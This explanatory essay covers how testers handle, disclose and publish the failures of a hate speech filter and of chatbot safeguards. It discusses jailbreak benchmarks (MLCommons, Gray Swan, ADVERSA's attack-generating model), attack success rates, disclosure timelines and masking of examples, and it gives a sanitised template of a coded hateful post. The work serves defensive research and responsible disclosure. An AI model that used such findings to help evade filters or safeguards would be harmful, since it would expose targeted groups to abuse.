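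Hash lists are most useful for illegal images, because a platform can identify a known image without keeping a copy. An exact hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so many systems use looser hashes that also match resized or lightly edited copies. Looser hashes sometimes match unrelated pictures, and neither type can detect a new image.

False matches can far outnumber real ones. Amazon's *CSAM transparency report 2025* describes how the company scanned billions of items from the public web before training its models. Amazon removed 1,098,047 possible CSAM items and reported them to NCMEC. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the software had compared hashes with a database of known material. After human review, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 items and withdrew the other 99.6% of its reports. NCMEC said that the reports had contained no actionable information.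 If Amazon scanned two billion items, the software wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800, but real CSAM was so rare that the mistakes still far outnumbered it. Human review exposed the problem, so a company shouldn't treat a match as proof.

Hashes are much less effective at hiding text. If the company shared a hash of the coded term, an evader could hash every word in a large slang dictionary and find the match in seconds.

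### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long unique code that the owner puts in a file so that AI developers can find the file and leave it out of their training data. BIG-bench, a large test of language models, introduced the idea in 2022.

Filtering test material out of training data by its canary string depends entirely on developers' cooperation. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could reproduce the BIG-bench string, as could the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that the test entered their training data, although a model may have learned the string from a blog post about the test. Google chooses to filter by the text of test questions instead of the string. This also catches copies that have lost the string, but only for tests that Google knows about.

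The company should put a marker in every row of any file it publishes, because people often copy single posts. If the file contains hateful material, someone who wants to train a hateful model can search for the marker too. Markers are therefore a good way to keep a public test fair, but they do little to keep harmful text from people who want it.

### Sorting the 80 posts

Suppose the retrained filter catches all 50 posts with the coded term but still misses the 20 sarcastic ones. Annotators using the company's rewritten rules decide that six of the 10 vague cases are allowed and the other four, which the filter still misses, are not.

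| Posts | What to do with them | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 that the new rules allow | Share openly | An evader gains nothing from permitted posts, and they show other companies where a rule was unclear |
| 24 that the filter still misses | Share with vetted researchers | They still work on the site, but outsiders might find a repair |
| 50 with the coded term | Delete after repair | The developers have learned what they can from them, and the term may still defeat other filters |

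The company should reword the six public posts, since anyone could find out who wrote them by searching for the exact text. The 24 restricted posts include any of the 30 near the threshold that the filter still misclassifies after retraining.

Before deleting the 50 posts, the company should test the repaired filter on new posts that use the term, which it can now find with a keyword search. If the filter catches all of 60 new posts, its miss rate for the term is probably below 5%. The company could also privately warn other platforms about the term. It will need to keep some record of the term, because a filter built from scratch next year might miss it again. A few short templates containing the term and a placeholder for the target would be enough, and they would be less unpleasant to read than 50 real posts. The company should keep these templates in the restricted store.

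### Whether gates are fair

Critics object that access restrictions favour large institutions. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) examined LAION-400M, an open collection of images and captions, and found pornographic and misogynistic material in it. It still opposed withdrawing the dataset, because other collections of that size had stayed inside large organisations, and it preferred a stricter licence.

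An application for access may require a university email address, approval from an ethics board, a lawyer's signature and a secure server. A researcher at a small Kenyan university might have none of these but know the coded Swahili insults that a filter designed in California misses. Nobody seems to have counted how many such researchers are refused or never apply. Access controls can also shut out people who did nothing wrong. After the attempted sales, UK Biobank closed its platform to all 28,582 of its researchers, some of whom reported that they had missed thesis deadlines or might miss them.

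Defenders of gated access can reply that openness also harms people in poorer countries, who are among the targets of the hate speech that leaked material helps to spread. A stricter licence would be fairer than gated access, but Jewitt and colleagues' results suggest that few downstream users would ever see its terms.

Gatekeepers can remove some of the unfairness without publishing everything. They could accept a reference from a known local organisation in place of a university's approval, decide within a fixed time, and let an independent panel hear appeals, so that a company can't reject someone just for being a critic. The company could also run a researcher's filter on the 24 posts and report only how many the filter caught. The posts would stay with the company, so the researcher wouldn't need a secure server. People who want to study the wording would still need to read the posts.

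The objection to restricting access is strongest for ordinary hate speech, which is easy to find anyway. It is much weaker for 24 posts that still get past a working filter, because a leak could do real harm and few people need the text.

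## Publishing a filter's failures without publishing a bypass

Most people who could use a test's findings will never apply for access to the failure cases. Another platform may only want to know whether its own filter is likely to have the same gap, and a customer may only want to know which filter to buy. To inform them, the tester has to publish some findings, which people who want to evade the filter can also read.

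### How much a report helps an evader

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI systems, has a detailed policy on this problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a text only documents a weakness or makes it materially easier or cheaper to exploit.

One way to measure the difference is to count the attempts a person needs to get a post past the filter. If the filter misses a fraction p of some kind of post, each success takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average. With the 8% miss rate in the running example, someone who knows nothing about the filter needs an average of 12.5 attempts to get a hateful post through. Suppose the test included 60 sarcastic posts and the filter missed 20 of them. Someone who reads those figures in a report can write sarcastic posts instead and needs an average of three attempts. If the filter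 misses every post with the coded term, someone who learns the term from a report needs only one.

The figure of three overstates the harm, because people who evade filters probably already know that software is bad at sarcasm. They therefore learn little from the sarcasm figures but a lot from the coded term.

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The text of the 80 missed posts is what he calls a data hazard, because the danger lies in the details. The suggestion that coded words get past filters is an idea hazard, because it can help evaders even without details. An attention hazard arises when information is already available but pointing to it makes people more likely to use it. If the company announced that one word accounted for 50 of its 80 misses, evaders would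 know the word was worth looking for, even if the company didn't name it.

### Severity, spread and repair

A tester can say more about a bypass that lets insults through than about one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, because the first does far less damage. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale is based on the capability an attacker gains, the scope of the bypass and how easy it is to deploy. Capability is an awkward measure for hate speech, because someone who gets a hateful post past a filter gains an audience but no new capability.

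A weakness that many filters share is more dangerous to publish, because a repair at one company leaves the others exposed. Other companies also most need to know about this kind of weakness, so the tester should usually tell them privately before publishing it. Publishing is also more dangerous when a weakness is easy to exploit at scale. Software can put a coded word into 100,000 posts in seconds. Convincing sarcasm used to take a person some thought, although language models have made it easier to produce.

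When to publish often depends on whether the failure can be fixed. If the company can retrain its filter within a month to catch a coded term, waiting a month to publish removes most of the danger on its own site. Nobody knows how to make a filter catch all sarcasm, so waiting won't make it safe to publish the sarcastic posts that got through. The tester might as well publish the general finding now and keep the posts private.

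A tester can publish a withheld detail later, but nobody can recall a published one once other people have copied it. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. This is sensible, but a tester who applies this standard only to publication could justify withholding almost anything. Withholding can also lead to serious harm, for instance if a platform relies on a faulty filter during a wave of threats against a minority. The tester should compare the worst realistic outcomes of both choices.

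### What MLCommons published and withheld

MLCommons released the benchmark in October 2026. It tests chatbots rather than moderation filters, but its publishers faced the same choice. They sent eight language models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, including hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. They then sent the same requests disguised with known jailbreaks. An automated judge made up of language models rated 11.1% of the answers to the plain requests unsafe, and 18.7% of the answers to the disguised ones.

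| | Public | Only for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Overall results for each named model; averages across the models for each harm and each broad category of attack | Each model's results for each harm and each category of attack |
| Attacks | The categories and how MLCommons chose among them | The specific attacks, the disguised requests and the code |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, prompts and thresholds |

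MLCommons had reason to keep the attacks secret, even though all of them came from published research, practitioners' reports or outside submissions, and the original requests came from a public practice set. It had tried the attacks in various configurations on three models and kept the configurations that worked best, so its file would save an attacker that search. A collection of public material can therefore help an attacker in ways that no single item in it does.

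The secrecy also keeps the disguised requests out of developers' training data. The judge's details are withheld mainly to protect the test, since they would help a developer tailor answers to the judge but seem of little use to anyone seeking harmful answers. A publisher should say which of these reasons applies to each item, because outsiders may accept secrecy more readily when it protects the public than when it protects a test.

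The published averages still help attackers a little. In the two most effective categories, the judge scored about a third of the answers as unsafe, compared with 12 to 15% in the least effective ones. An attacker who uses the best categories needs about three attempts for each unsafe answer, instead of more than five when choosing categories at random. But earlier research had already found that those categories work well, so publishing the averages helps attackers less than this difference implies.

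MLCommons has become more open over time. It did not name any of the models it tested in the first version of the benchmark, released in October 2025.

### Results for each model and each harm

A model's overall grade is little guide to how it handles sexual content, which a company choosing a chatbot for teenagers would want to know. Maple and colleagues withheld the separate results for every harm because they could not yet give proper margins of error.

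Part of the problem is that each model answered only 24 plain requests about each harm. One unsafe answer would give a measured rate of 4.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. Even with no unsafe answers, the true rate could be as high as about 12%. The disguised requests were more numerous, but they were all versions of the same 24.

The judge also makes mistakes. When Maple and colleagues compared it with human labels, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers, and more of the unsafe ones, would flag at least 37.9% of all answers. This one flagged only 18.7%, even when the requests were disguised. The answers that people labelled were presumably harder to judge, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the results,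 let alone calculate a margin for one model and one harm.

MLCommons adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish such sensitive results only with margins of error. This is a good rule even for less sensitive subjects, because an unreliable ranking could lead a customer to choose the worse model.

Even if better measurements lead to more openness about other harms, Maple and colleagues expect to keep publishing only averages across models for weapons capable of mass casualties. The worst outcomes would be catastrophic, and a lack of specialised knowledge is one of the main things that stops attackers.

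Child-safety experts told MLCommons that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, and Maple and colleagues expect to publish them in future. A hotline could use them to decide which developer to press first or which model's output to look for. Offenders could use the same results to choose a model, but they already share this kind of advice, and hotlines generally can't generate the material to test the models themselves. The experts' advice therefore seems right, although the case for publishing would be stronger if the developers could still repair the models. Anyone can download all eight, so the old versions will remain in use.

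### Benchmarks with other rules

Some researchers want attacks to be public. JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, requires submitted attacks to be released openly, according to Maple and colleagues. Anyone can then rerun an attack and check the reported score, but developers can also train on the attacks used in the test.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its test items private but publishes detailed results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives figures for each model even for chemical and biological weapons, where MLCommons expects to publish only averages. In November 2026 it listed a 5.7% chance that one attempt would break the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker can work out from these figures that it takes about 18 attempts to break Gemini's safeguards and about 71 to break GPT's,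 but not what to type. Both models run on their developers' own computers, so the developers can still improve the safeguards. That makes publishing detailed results easier to defend for these two models than it would be for the eight that MLCommons tested.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) withholds the prompts that defeated chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, because their exact wording could help attackers without much benefit to research. Other researchers can ask for them. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three companies before publishing, reasoning that the techniques were well known and involved no new technical flaw. That is a reasonable argument against a long delay, but a weak reason not to email the companies, since a developer may know about a technique without knowing that its latest model is vulnerable to it.

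The paper also lists among its releases the language model that wrote the attacks. Owiredu-Ashley trained it because ordinary models often refuse such requests, as GPT-4 did about 85% of the time in early trials. Someone with the trained model could generate new prompts and wouldn't need the withheld ones. An expert could probably build a similar model, since the training took only about ten hours on one graphics processor. The release would therefore mostly help people who lack that skill, the same people whom withholding the prompts was most likely to stop.

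### Whether secrecy protects anyone

Supporters of openness argue that outsiders need the evidence to find mistakes, and that companies are slow to fix flaws nobody else knows about. They also doubt that such flaws stay secret for long.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how easily a company can ignore a private report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a technique that got its model to give instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Even companies that pay for reports may keep them secret indefinitely. Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

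Under the norms of responsible disclosure, researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software typically tell the developer first and the public later. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, credits these norms with helping to get many flaws fixed sooner after they are found. But it also warns that flaws in machine learning are often fundamentally different. A programmer may be able to correct a faulty line of code completely, whereas a retrained filter may still miss half the posts of the kind it was retrained to catch.

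AI has made even short periods of secrecy harder to defend. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) cites a software flaw that several groups using language models reported while the first report was still confidential. If honest researchers can find the same flaw independently, criminals can too. Bachmeyer concludes that developers should refuse to keep flaws found by AI secret and should fix them in public as fast as possible.

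This argument is weaker for a private moderation filter. Volunteers can help repair open-source software once they know about a flaw, but only the company can retrain its filter. Still, Bachmeyer's point about rediscovery is a good reason to keep the delay short, because some of the people who use a coded term will notice that their posts stay up.

The case for withholding details of a bypass looks strongest when developers can't recall the software. The NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of a model's weights. If a company releases a filter's weights, some websites will keep using the old version after a better one comes out, and a published bypass will keep working on them.

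However, a determined evader can also download such a filter and test posts on it in private, so secrecy mainly protects these websites from less determined evaders, who are probably much more common.

The arguments for openness mostly support publishing failure rates, test methods and kinds of failure, then more detail once the flaw is fixed. They seldom require publishing the wording of a bypass that still works. The main exception is when a developer ignores a serious flaw for months. Even then, the tester should first try publishing only that the flaw exists and how long the developer has known about it.

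### Believing a result without seeing the evidence

Suppose the company publishes its 8% miss rate but none of the posts. The company has a reason to make the rate look low, just as an outside critic might have a reason to make it look high. Readers need some assurance that whoever published the rate hasn't skewed it.

The company can provide part of this before the test. Once annotators have labelled the posts, it can publish a hash of the whole file. The hash reveals nothing about the posts, because nobody could guess the contents of a file with thousands of them. If the company runs the filter and later relabels 30 of the missed posts as harmless, the file will no longer match the published hash.

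A reviewer with access to the file can check the hash and rerun the filter on every post without reading any of them. To check the labels, the reviewer could read a random 20 of the 80 misses. If all 20 are hateful, then very likely fewer than ten of the 80 are mislabeled.

Misses that the company hid before calculating the hash are harder to find. Suppose the test also included 5,000 posts labeled "harmless", and the filter passed 4,900 of them. If the reviewer reads 300 of these and finds nothing hateful, there could still be about 49 hidden misses among the 4,900, enough to raise the true miss rate from 8% to about 12%. The posts in this extra reading are mostly harmless, so it adds little to the reviewer's exposure. The reviewer also can't easily tell whether the company left difficult posts out of the file altogether, unless the company kept a record of how it collected the posts.

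Maple and colleagues recommend this general approach. MLCommons keeps its prompts, answers, labels and scores so that authorised auditors and researchers can examine them. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks, which is better than no review but not fully independent.

Formal standards for independence may not be enough either. The nonprofit Transluce (*Governance*) founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative offer from the company during an evaluation. Even without an offer, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to judge the company leniently.

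These are serious objections to trusting a reviewer's overall opinion of a company. They matter less when the reviewer only has to rerun a filter and count its failures, because a second reviewer would get the same number. The company should ask reviewers specific questions and let someone else choose the reviewers. It should also publish the reviewers' names, what they saw and who paid them.

Readers also need to know how much the withheld material matters. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and doesn't let developers remove unfavourable results. Publishing error rates also helps readers judge the results. If MLCommons hadn't published both its error rates and its overall results, outsiders couldn't discover that the two don't fit.

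Other researchers can sometimes check a finding without the original posts. If a report gives evidence that a commercial filter misses a third of sarcastic hate speech, they can collect their own examples and run them through the filter. Their figure won't match exactly, but a miss rate of 2% would cast doubt on the report. Nobody outside the company can do this with a private filter, so controlled review is most important for private filters.

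### Reporting a flaw to the developer

Suppose an outside auditor, and not the company, had found the 80 misses. The auditor should normally tell the company before the public, and could go about it like this:

1. Check whether it is legal to keep and send the material. If it may be CSAM, contact the appropriate authority and do not attach it to a report.
2. Find the developer's reporting channel, and read its terms before agreeing to secrecy.
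3. Describe the failure, how to reproduce it, and exactly which version of the filter the test used.
4. Tell other developers whose filters probably have the same weakness.
5. Propose a publication date.
6. Test the repaired filter on new posts, then publish.

Even finding the right channel can be hard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers didn't know about the ones that applied to them. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Few gave any guidance on CSAM, although sending it as evidence may itself be a crime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. Google told critics to use the feedback tools in its products, such as a thumbs-down button, which gives no room to explain a technique.

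Longpre and colleagues built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI, to address some of these problems. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw, so a hate speech filter that misses a coded term would qualify. The person reporting first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves CSAM. If it involves CSAM, the tool stops the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise, they fill in at least six fields and can then send the same report to several developers and public bodies.

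Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need a flaw report to give the model, its version, the sender's location and whether the sender used a website or another route, but most forms ask only for the model's name. For a moderation filter, the auditor should add the threshold and the scores. Developers also want to know whether the sender has published the flaw or is about to, because that determines how quickly they must act. A central database of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports.

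There is no agreed period between telling the developer and telling the public. MLCommons gave developers 14 days' notice of its results. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, generally allows no more than 60 days for security flaws in publicly available systems, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making an honest effort. But Transluce puts most failures involving hate speech in a separate group and decides case by case whether to give notice. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or just keep customers from choosing a safer product.

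By those criteria, the auditor should tell the company about the coded term before publishing it, because the company can fix that failure quickly and publication would help people evade the filter. The finding about sarcasm could go straight into a public report. Transluce may give no notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or don't promise them a safe harbour.

Standards bodies are starting to require such practices. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy and follow it. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* reports that the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 also covers coordinated disclosure and requires security tests before an AI system is released. HackerOne sells disclosure and testing services, so it has an interest in reading the standard broadly.

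Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade their severity, notify every affected company and set the publication date. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done similar work for software since 1988. Developers generally grade reports about their own models, so they can play down embarrassing ones. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale, which would at least let outsiders see the criteria.

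They would still let developers require some secrecy. A confidentiality agreement could cover harmful answers and full prompts. But researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. This would suit moderation filters well, since the public usually needs only a general description.

### The 80 misses as a published report

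Before it repairs the filter, the company in the running example could publish this:

> We tested our filter on 1,000 hateful posts and 5,000 harmless ones. It missed 80 of the hateful posts (8%, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points) and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Of the 80 misses, 50 used coded language, 20 were sarcastic, and 10 were posts on which our rules were unclear. A typical miss had this form: "The [CODED WORD] are [INSULT] and we should [THREAT]." The writer replaces the name of a group with an ordinary word. We have withheld the posts, their scores and the coded language. Readers therefore can't check our labels, but a university researcher we did not pay has reread a sample and rerun the test.

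The example is sanitised, meaning it shows the kind of failure but can't be used to reproduce one. A developer at another company can learn from it to check for coded names, then search for the terms used on their own site. An evader learns that some ordinary word gets past the filter, but still has to find out which one.

The report says "coded language" because revealing that all 50 posts used the same term would be an attention hazard while the filter still misses that term. Readers may therefore think that the filter is bad at coded language in general, when one repair would fix most of the misses. Once the repair works, the company should explain that a single term was responsible, but it should still not print the term, which may get past other companies' filters.

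The company could easily publish too much by accident. For example, it might publish a real post with the most offensive words masked but the coded term readable, next to a table of the rewordings testers tried and the filter's score for each. The table would show exactly which change takes a post below the threshold, and an evader could make the same change to any other post. This would make the publication a bypass, even though it contains less offensive language than many newspaper articles about hate speech.

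A report can also disclose too little. If the company said only that its filter "has difficulty with some content", it would give evaders nothing, but other developers wouldn't know what to check and customers couldn't compare the filter with a rival.

The company can test a draft before publishing it. It could give two colleagues who didn't work on the filter ten posts that the filter caught, let only one of them read the draft, and count how many attempts each needs to get an altered version of each post through. If the colleague who read the draft succeeds on almost every attempt and the other needs a dozen per post, the draft reveals too much. With only two people the result would be rough, and the company would have to store the successful versions with its other failure cases.

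## Showing harmful examples to readers

A report can upset its readers even if it reveals no way past the filter. Any decent filter would block a post of the form "ALL [GROUP] ARE [WELL-KNOWN SLUR]", so printing the real words wouldn't help anyone evade it, but it could upset a reader who belongs to the group. Other examples look harmless but could help evaders. Suppose some people use "umbrellas" as a coded name for the same group, and the filter allows "Another family of umbrellas has moved into our street". In a real case like this, printing the coded word would show evaders how to get past the filter.

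Authors need to check each example for both problems, because solving one often doesn't solve the other. Masking the slur in the first post makes it a little less unpleasant, but the second post contains no offensive word to mask.

### Who an example can hurt

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest guidance on harm to readers. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the field that builds software to handle language.) The paper classifies harm from text in three ways: by type, such as hate speech, misinformation or stereotypes; by whether the researchers were looking for it; and by whom it affects.

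A team testing a hate speech filter seeks out harmful content, while a team building a spell-checker from web pages may come across it by accident. The content the filter team finds is usually more concentrated, but the team can prepare for it. Readers of a paper on hate speech filters also expect some hate speech, so a warning is probably more useful on the spell-checker paper.

Kirk and colleagues identify three groups at risk: the people the data represents, the people who work with it, and the people who read or review the research. Quoting a stereotype without comment can harm the first group even if none of them reads the quotation, because repeating the stereotype may strengthen it.

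Reviewers can't skip harmful examples as easily as other readers, because they have agreed to judge the whole paper. Kirk and colleagues describe a fictional reviewer who found a death threat against Muslims in a paper on hate speech. The paper had a warning, but the reviewer was still uncomfortable and called such quotes "distracting and useless". Kirk and colleagues think that papers sometimes need examples to show how serious a problem is, but that authors should justify each one. There seem to be no figures on how often such examples upset real reviewers.

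Quoting hateful text carelessly can also hurt the author, because people may take a sentence out of context and treat it as the author's own view. Researchers in this field already attract hostility. After one team published a paper on online misogyny, strangers abused them and posted their private details online, and politicians publicly attacked them.

Authors may misjudge how disturbing their own examples are. Kirk and colleagues cite research in which men and conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. An author from outside the targeted group could pay a willing member of that group to read the draft.

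### Kirk and colleagues' advice and HarmCheck

Kirk and colleagues sum up their advice on presentation as "preview – distance – disclaim – respect", which they adapted from journalism.

Authors put a clear warning at least a page before the first harmful example. They distance themselves from the content by using as few examples as possible and making it obvious that the words are not their own, for instance with grey type or a watermark across the quotation. They can also replace slurs and the names of groups with placeholders.

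Disclaimers matter most when an example contains misinformation. An author who quotes a false claim about a vaccine should print the correct information beside it. Authors show respect by removing usernames and by not describing a group in the terms its abusers use.

HarmCheck, the documentation standard that Kirk and colleagues propose, turns this advice into a short form. Authors write a statement on each of the four points, although the one on disclaiming is optional. They also describe who was at risk during the research and how the team protected them. Kirk and colleagues intend the form to start a discussion, not to be a compliance exercise.

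The HarmCheck paper applies its form to three earlier papers. The audit of LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions, blurred its offensive images and put them in an appendix after a blank page. A paper on hateful emoji printed its warning in red and its examples in grey. It could replace a vowel in a slur with an asterisk, but an asterisk over an emoji would have hidden the whole symbol. Two of the three papers share an author with HarmCheck, so they illustrate the form more than they test it.

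HarmCheck has no question about whether an example could be used to bypass a filter. An author could fill it in conscientiously and still print a coded term that gets past moderation, so anyone who uses it for a filter test should add that question.

It is unclear whether anyone outside the team has adopted HarmCheck, though other researchers may follow its advice without naming it. Two of its four creators soon helped develop RiskCards, a framework for documenting the risks of a particular use of a language model, presented in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). Some conferences already make authors fill in a checklist on responsible research, and adding a question or two to it would probably reach more people than a separate voluntary form.

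### What inconsistent masking costs

The most common way to soften an example is to replace some letters in a swear word with asterisks. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications* (Nozza and Hovy, 2023) surveyed 150 papers from three language-technology conferences and a workshop on online abuse, all held in 2021.

One review of papers found no consistent way of masking offensive words. Some authors masked the first vowel, some the first letter, and some nearly the whole word. A few masked the same word in two ways in one paper, or masked one slur and printed another in full. Others added an asterisk without removing a letter. Authors tended not to mask swear words in languages other than English, so speakers of those languages often got no protection.

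Readers can't always tell which word has been masked. "B\*\*\*er", for example, could be banner, butter or badger. Masking only the first vowel helps, since "b\*nner" is easy to guess, but "b\*tter" could still be batter, better, bitter or butter. A fluent reader can usually work out a swear word from the context, but people who learned English at school may not, because schools don't teach these words. Neither Nozza nor Hovy is a native speaker, and both have had this difficulty.

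Later researchers have trouble finding masked words. If authors keep the first letter of a six-letter word and mask one or more of the other five, they can write it in 31 ways (2⁵ − 1). Someone looking for every paper that discusses the word would have to search for all 31 versions.

Masking also makes tests harder to repeat. A researcher who copies a masked post into a filter is testing a different post, because language software often ignores masked words or treats them as unknown. For example, a filter may miss "b\*tter" but catch "butter".

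Nozza and Hovy's solution is PrOf, a list of 203 swear words in five languages with software that masks the first vowel of each, which makes masking more consistent. Readers can look up a masked word's meaning or use the software to restore the original, which helps non-native speakers. But PrOf can't keep coded terms hidden, because anyone can remove the mask and because these terms are usually ordinary words that wouldn't be on the list.

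### Whether content warnings work

Fewer than 20% of the papers in the survey warned readers about offensive content, and most of those that did printed the words unmasked. Experiments suggest that a warning alone doesn't protect readers enough.

Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of 12 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023). According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Caution*, in five studies people who received a warning were more anxious before they saw the material, and in nine the warning made no difference to how distressed they felt afterwards. Warnings also had no effect on how well people understood what they read. *Trigger Warnings Are Trivially Helpful* (2019) reports that people with a history of trauma responded much like everyone else.

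These results may not apply fully to research papers. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, the meta-analysis covered only warnings that material might stir up memories or emotions linked to past experiences. It excluded general warnings such as age ratings. A note that a paper "contains offensive language" falls somewhere between the two.

Warnings also don't lead many people to look away. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning viewed the content anyway, out of curiosity. People seem to overestimate how likely they are to look away. In *Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings*, 48% of students thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material.

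The wording of a warning may matter. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports an experiment in which 143 adults watched a violent 12-minute film. One group received a warning that described the violence and the reactions it might cause, another was told only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction. All three groups felt about equally anxious afterwards, but over the next three days the group given the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than the group given the detailed one.

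*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this experiment and a second study that warnings are most beneficial when they specify the content and likely reactions. That seems to overstate the benefit, at least in the film experiment. The people who saw only an age restriction didn't have the extra memories either, so a detailed warning may simply avoid the harm that a vague one does.

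Still, an author who prints a warning might as well make it specific, for example "Page 6 quotes three hateful posts about Muslims, one of which threatens violence."

Advice on coping might make warnings more effective. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), people felt less distressed by unpleasant pictures if the warning also told them to distract themselves. In one of the paper's two studies, advice to think about the picture differently also helped. But a reviewer who is trying not to think about an example can't assess it properly, and neither study tested distressing text.

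The evidence is weak for another argument for warnings, that they show readers consideration. *Sending Signals* (2025) found that warnings had no overall effect on students' perceptions. In the film experiment, all three groups felt respected, including the one that got no warning.

As with annotators, the best reason to warn readers is to give them a choice. About a tenth of the young people in the diary study did look away. Others may prefer to read the paper later or in private. An editor who sees the warning can ask reviewers, before sending them the paper, whether they are willing to read the examples. Medical teachers quoted in *Applying Trauma‐Informed Principles to Support Learner Engagement and Wellbeing* liked that warnings let students prepare without telling anyone about a past trauma. Bridgland still uses warnings in class, but tells students that the warnings won't change how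 the material makes them feel.

### Choosing how to show an example

Authors have five main options, which they can combine:

| Option | Benefit to readers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the example out | Nobody has to read it | Readers can't judge the problem for themselves |
| Paraphrase it | Removes the worst wording and makes the original poster harder to trace | The author may change the post to suit the argument |
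| Mask some letters | Makes the word slightly less harsh | Some readers won't recognise it |
| Move it to an appendix | People can decide whether to look | Reviewers may still have to read it |
| Print it in full with a warning | Readers see exactly what the problem is | Those who read on get the full force of it |

Leaving an example out is the only option that always hides a bypass. A paraphrase can also hide one if the author replaces the part that got past the filter. The other three options are suitable only for examples that wouldn't help someone evade the filter.

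The company in the running example has three kinds of failure to explain, so it needs about three examples, not 80. Its published report already has a template for the coded posts. Templates are much worse at conveying sarcasm, which depends on the exact words, so the company could illustrate the 20 sarcastic posts with one new post about an invented group, such as "How generous of the [INVENTED GROUP] to leave us one parking space." It should ask a colleague whether the new post resembles the originals. The posts on which its rules were unclear are probably mild enough to paraphrase in the main text.

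### Whether masking hides what abuse is like

Some scholars think researchers are too squeamish about quoting abuse. Nozza and Hovy cite the media scholar Emma Jane, who argued in 2014 that academics should report online abuse of women in full, because euphemisms and general descriptions can't convey its hostility. A politician who reads that a journalist received "offensive messages" may imagine rude remarks about her articles, when strangers had described how they would rape her.

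The HateBuffer trial gives this argument some support, because people rated hateful comments as less severe when the tool softened them or hid their targets. Placeholders also hide the targeted group, so they may make abuse look milder than it is. The trial didn't test asterisks, which leave more of the original visible.

Nozza and Hovy agree that researchers should report hate speech without understating its severity, but consider masking the best compromise. They argue that people who can't bear to read slurs should still be able to do research on hate speech, especially if they belong to a targeted group or have suffered abuse. These people seldom need a full quotation to know what abuse is like.

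An author can also describe a message precisely without quoting it. "A threat to rape her that included her home address" is much more informative than "offensive messages", and it spares readers the wording. Journalists have faced the same choice. The Online News Association's *Hate speech and actions* reports that after a Danish newspaper published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in 2005, some news organisations reprinted them so that readers could see what the dispute was about, while others described them briefly.

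Jane's argument is strongest when the readers have never received such abuse and can do something about it, as legislators can. Even then, one or two full quotations would probably be enough. The argument is much weaker for a report on a filter's mistakes, whose readers mainly want to know what kind of post got through. Anyone who needs the original wording to repair a filter can apply for access to the failure cases.
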